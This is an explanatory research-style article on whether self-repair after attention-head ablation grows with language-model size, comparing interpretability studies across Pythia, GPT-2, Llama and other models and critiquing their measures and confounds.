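Whether self-repair grows with model size also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a head in a small model contributes 1.0 to a logit and later components restore 0.5 after the head is ablated, while a head in a large model contributes 0.2 and later components restore 0.16. The share restored is higher in the large model, at 80 percent rather than 50, but the amount restored is about two thirds smaller. More responding components would add nodes to a circuit, but neither figure counts them.

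### Why it might grow, and why it might not

The simplest argument that self-repair grows with model size is that only components after the ablated one can respond, and larger models usually have more of these. The table below shows how many heads are in the layers after a head three quarters of the way through each model. GPT-2 small's first name-movers are at this depth.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in later layers |
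|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 224 |

More heads also make it more likely that several can do the same job. But this argument depends on the number of layers and heads, not the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, though it has no more heads that could respond to an ablation.

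People also argue that losing a head matters less in a large model because each head is a smaller share of the whole. That is probably true, but it isn't self-repair, because the head did little and nothing compensated for its loss.

The final rescaling can also repair about the same share of the loss when each head contributes less. In the earlier example, a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it raised the remaining logit by 2 percent, which restored 0.29, or 58 percent of the loss. If two heads split that contribution equally, removing one subtracts 0.25 and raises the remaining logit by about 1 percent. This restores 0.01 × 14.75, or about 0.15, which is 59 percent of the smaller loss.

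Self-repair could also plausibly weaken as models grow. A larger model has room for a separate head for each variant of a job, while a small one has to use a few heads for many purposes. If one head copies the names of people and another copies the names of places, the second may not respond when the first is missing. A deeper model can also have longer chains of steps, in which later heads do worse without the output of earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too complex or resource-intensive for several heads to perform one after another, which would leave those tasks without backups at any model size.

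### Measurements at different sizes

Rushing and Nanda plotted self-repair for individual heads and its average for each layer in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They conclude that self-repair exists robustly across model sizes and families, but they don't claim that larger models repair more.

Their plots aren't suited to testing for a trend with model size, because they show repair in logits on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributes most. A model whose heads have larger direct effects can show more repair because there is more to restore. Dividing by the direct effect would correct for this, but it produces the extreme values described earlier. The samples also differ in size, with a million tokens for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and fewer for the others. All the tokens came from the Pile, which is the training text of the Pythia models but not of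 GPT-2 or Llama.

The Chinchilla result can't extend the series because its figure of about 70 percent comes from ablating whole layers on factual prompts. In GPT-2 small, which is about one sixtieth the size, Gong and colleagues knocked out name-mover heads with a direct contribution of 2.52, but the net loss was only 0.28, so 89 percent was compensated. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that self-repair weakens as models grow, but the difference could just as easily come from the task, the choice of components or the type of ablation.

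*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports the result that most favours growth with model size. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed most of the gain from repeated text in GPT-2 small but less than 5 percent of it in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. But five heads are 3.5 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small and only 1.3 percent of those in GPT-2 medium, so the experiment removed a smaller part of the larger model. The losses could also be small without any response to the ablation. Pythia-2.8B, which is larger than all three GPT-2 models, lost 41.3 percent of the gain.

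### Eight models on one induction task

Gong and colleagues made the widest comparison using a single procedure. They tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on random token sequences that repeat once, and measured the log-probability of the correct tokens in the second copy. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. They then used co-ablation to choose the ten other heads whose importance grew most when those four were removed.

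To test the choice, they ablated all fourteen heads on new sequences and measured the fall in log-probability. They divided this by the average fall when ten random heads replaced the ten chosen ones in the ablated set. A value of 1 means the chosen heads were no better than random. The table lists the models in order of size and also includes two other ways of choosing the ten heads.

| Model | Chosen by co-ablation | Chosen by single ablation in the intact model | Next-strongest induction heads |
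|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

The co-ablation scores don't rise with model size. Their rank correlation with parameter count is about 0.02, or slightly negative without Qwen. Three of the four largest models score below 3, while the second smallest scores 6.57.

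The three Pythia models are the fairest comparison, because they belong to one family. Their scores rise from 1.88 to 6.57 and then fall to 4.98. The two other columns rise and fall in the same way, although neither selects heads by their response to an ablation. The pattern therefore probably reflects how these models do induction in general, or how much damage the random sets did, rather than a self-repair benefit from extra layers and heads. Pythia-160M does have far fewer of both than Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same number as each other.

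The score is also a poor measure of repair because it is a ratio of total losses, so a model that depends heavily on its four primary heads gets a low score for that reason alone. Suppose that ablating the primary heads causes a loss of 1.0 in one model and 4.0 in another. In both models, also ablating ten random heads adds nothing, while ablating the ten chosen heads instead adds 4.0. The scores are 5.0 / 1.0 = 5 and 8.0 / 4.0 = 2, even though the chosen heads contributed equally in both models.

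Qwen's score of 22.46 looks like exceptional redundancy in a large model, but it needn't involve heads that switch on after a failure. Plain attribution patching, which can't detect fully dormant backups, selected ten heads that scored 22.36. If the two methods selected mostly the same heads, those heads were already active before any ablation. Some redundancy may well be present, since single ablations selected a much less damaging set.

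Co-ablation found important heads in every model. Even in the weakest case, ablating the ten chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 1.97 more than ablating random ones, making the probability about seven times lower. This is good evidence that four heads don't account for the whole behaviour in any of these models, which range from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The test doesn't measure the amount of self-repair in any of them, because it never compares a head's output before and after the primary heads are removed.

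### What grows in the Pythia models?

For each model, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in the copying circuits for all five token-frequency conditions and measured how much of the full circuit's accuracy these edges retained. The share fell with model size, from 71 percent in Pythia-70M to 14 percent in Pythia-1.4B, and they describe this trend as consistent with "increasing pathway redundancy".

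They reason that when a model has several routes to the answer, the search can keep one route under one condition and another under the next. Few edges then appear in every circuit, although each circuit works. Circuits from repeated searches under the same condition also overlapped less in the larger models. In Pythia-70M, 68 to 73 percent of edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 21 to 27 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

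Either redundant routes or a noisier search would produce this pattern. If each search keeps an edge 95 percent of the time, that edge appears in all five circuits 77 percent of the time. If each search keeps it 80 percent of the time, that figure falls to 33 percent. A larger model has many more edges with effects close to the search's threshold, and small differences between prompts can determine which of them the search keeps.

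Much of the variation also seems to be in connections rather than heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core answered correctly about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent under the loose test, which also keeps the other outgoing edges of the core's components. The components shared by all five circuits were therefore nearly enough when they could use connections outside the core. Since a backup head would be a different component, this is evidence against reading the shrinking core as a sign that larger models have more backup heads.

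The researchers also found no intact spare circuits in the larger models. When they removed a copying circuit's edges and left all the others, accuracy was zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and at most 0.44 percent for the rest. The animacy study likewise found no usable second circuit in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Such tests don't rule out backups in later layers.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that bear on scale. One, by Méloux and colleagues (2025), found that in small networks trained on Boolean functions, the number of valid explanations for the same behaviour grew dramatically with network size. This makes it plausible that larger language models contain more candidate circuits, but it doesn't show that they compensate better when a component is damaged.

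Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm remained stable while the components that carried it out changed. Other heads can evidently take over a task as training changes the weights. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed, so a model could show either effect without the other.

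### What else changes with size?

Parameter count rarely changes alone, even within a model family. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads, and its graph has 10,009 possible edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410M. It scores slightly higher than the smaller model on some measures of agreement between circuits, which breaks the apparent trend. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that size varies with the shape of the graph, performance on the task and redundancy, and that five models are too few to separate their effects.

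Comparisons between model families also involve differences in architecture. When a head in the second-to-last layer is ablated, two MLP layers can respond in GPT-2 but only one in Pythia, because Pythia runs the attention and MLP in each layer in parallel. Two models with the same number of layers can therefore have different numbers of components able to repair the same loss.

The type of normalisation seems less of a problem in principle, since Rushing and Nanda note that RMSNorm, which Llama uses, can produce repair in the same way as LayerNorm. But unless researchers hold the normalisation divisor fixed, a difference in self-repair between two models may come from rescaling rather than from their heads and MLP layers.

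The models also differ in training. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the larger Pythia and Chinchilla models it might be compared with were not. In the table of eight models, the Qwen and Llama models are instruction-tuned. Tuning was associated with a lower percentage of repair in the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, so its effect could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

A task can also be hard for one model and easy for another. Pythia-70M copied the right token in 30 to 67 percent of cases, depending on how common the tokens were, while the four larger models did so in at least 92.9 percent. A model that can barely do a task has little behaviour to repair. A model that gives the right answer a large lead over the alternatives can lose much of that lead without any change in accuracy, which may look like self-repair.

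Even the same ablation may vary in severity with model size. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced everything outside their copying circuits with zeros, accuracy fell close to chance in the models with 410 million or more parameters. In the same models, the strict core stopped working under mean ablation. A larger model has many more components outside the circuit, and replacing them all may do more damage. Someone who tested only with zero ablation could mistake this damage for a lack of redundancy.

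The amount removed raises a similar problem, because Gong and colleagues ablated fourteen heads in every model. That is nearly 10 percent of the heads in Pythia-160M but 1.4 percent of those in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a fixed percentage wouldn't fully solve this, since the task may depend mostly on a few heads in one model and on many in another. It would be better to remove heads that together account for the same share of the direct contribution to the answer in every model.

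The Pythia family would allow a fairly clean test, because its models share their training text, run attention and MLP layers in parallel, and were trained without dropout. One could ablate heads that do the same job at the same relative depth in three of the models, then measure how much of the lost effect later components restore with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed. A difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would point to width, since they have the same number of layers and heads but the larger model's residual stream is twice as wide. Pythia-1B has the same width as Pythia-1.4B but eight fewer layers and a third as many heads, so a difference between those two would point to the number of layers and heads.

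### Larger circuits in larger models

Circuit size may be a poor substitute for such a test, even if more backups make a circuit bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in the same five models for two tasks, copying and subject-verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are"). The circuit sizes are averages, and those for copying are approximate.

| Model | Heads | Possible edges | Edges in copying circuit | Edges in agreement circuit |
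|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 410 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 910 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2,260 | 386 |

The agreement circuits grow with each step up in model size, and the largest has about thirteen times as many edges as the smallest. The copying circuits don't grow steadily, and the one in Pythia-1B is smaller than the one in Pythia-160M. If circuit size measured self-repair, whether self-repair grows with model size would depend on the task.

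Part of the growth in edges comes from how one counts them. Pythia-1.4B has eight times as many heads as Pythia-70M but 61 times as many possible edges, because each component can connect to every later one. The agreement circuit grew more slowly, so its share of the edges fell from 2.3 percent in the smallest model to 0.5 percent in the largest. Whether these circuits grow or shrink with model size therefore depends on whether one reports the number of edges or the percentage.

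The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each model. For copying, Pythia-410M's threshold was less than half of Pythia-1.4B's. A lower threshold keeps more edges, and moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, so the difference in thresholds could account for Pythia-410M's larger copying circuit. Pythia-410M's circuit was also more faithful, with a KL divergence from the full model of 0.29, compared with 0.50 for Pythia-1.4B, on the prompts used to set the threshold. Pythia-1.4B's circuit might have needed more edges to match its full model as closely.

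Circuit sizes would be easier to compare if the circuits were equally faithful, but they still wouldn't measure self-repair, because a faithful circuit can leave out dormant backups whatever the model's size.
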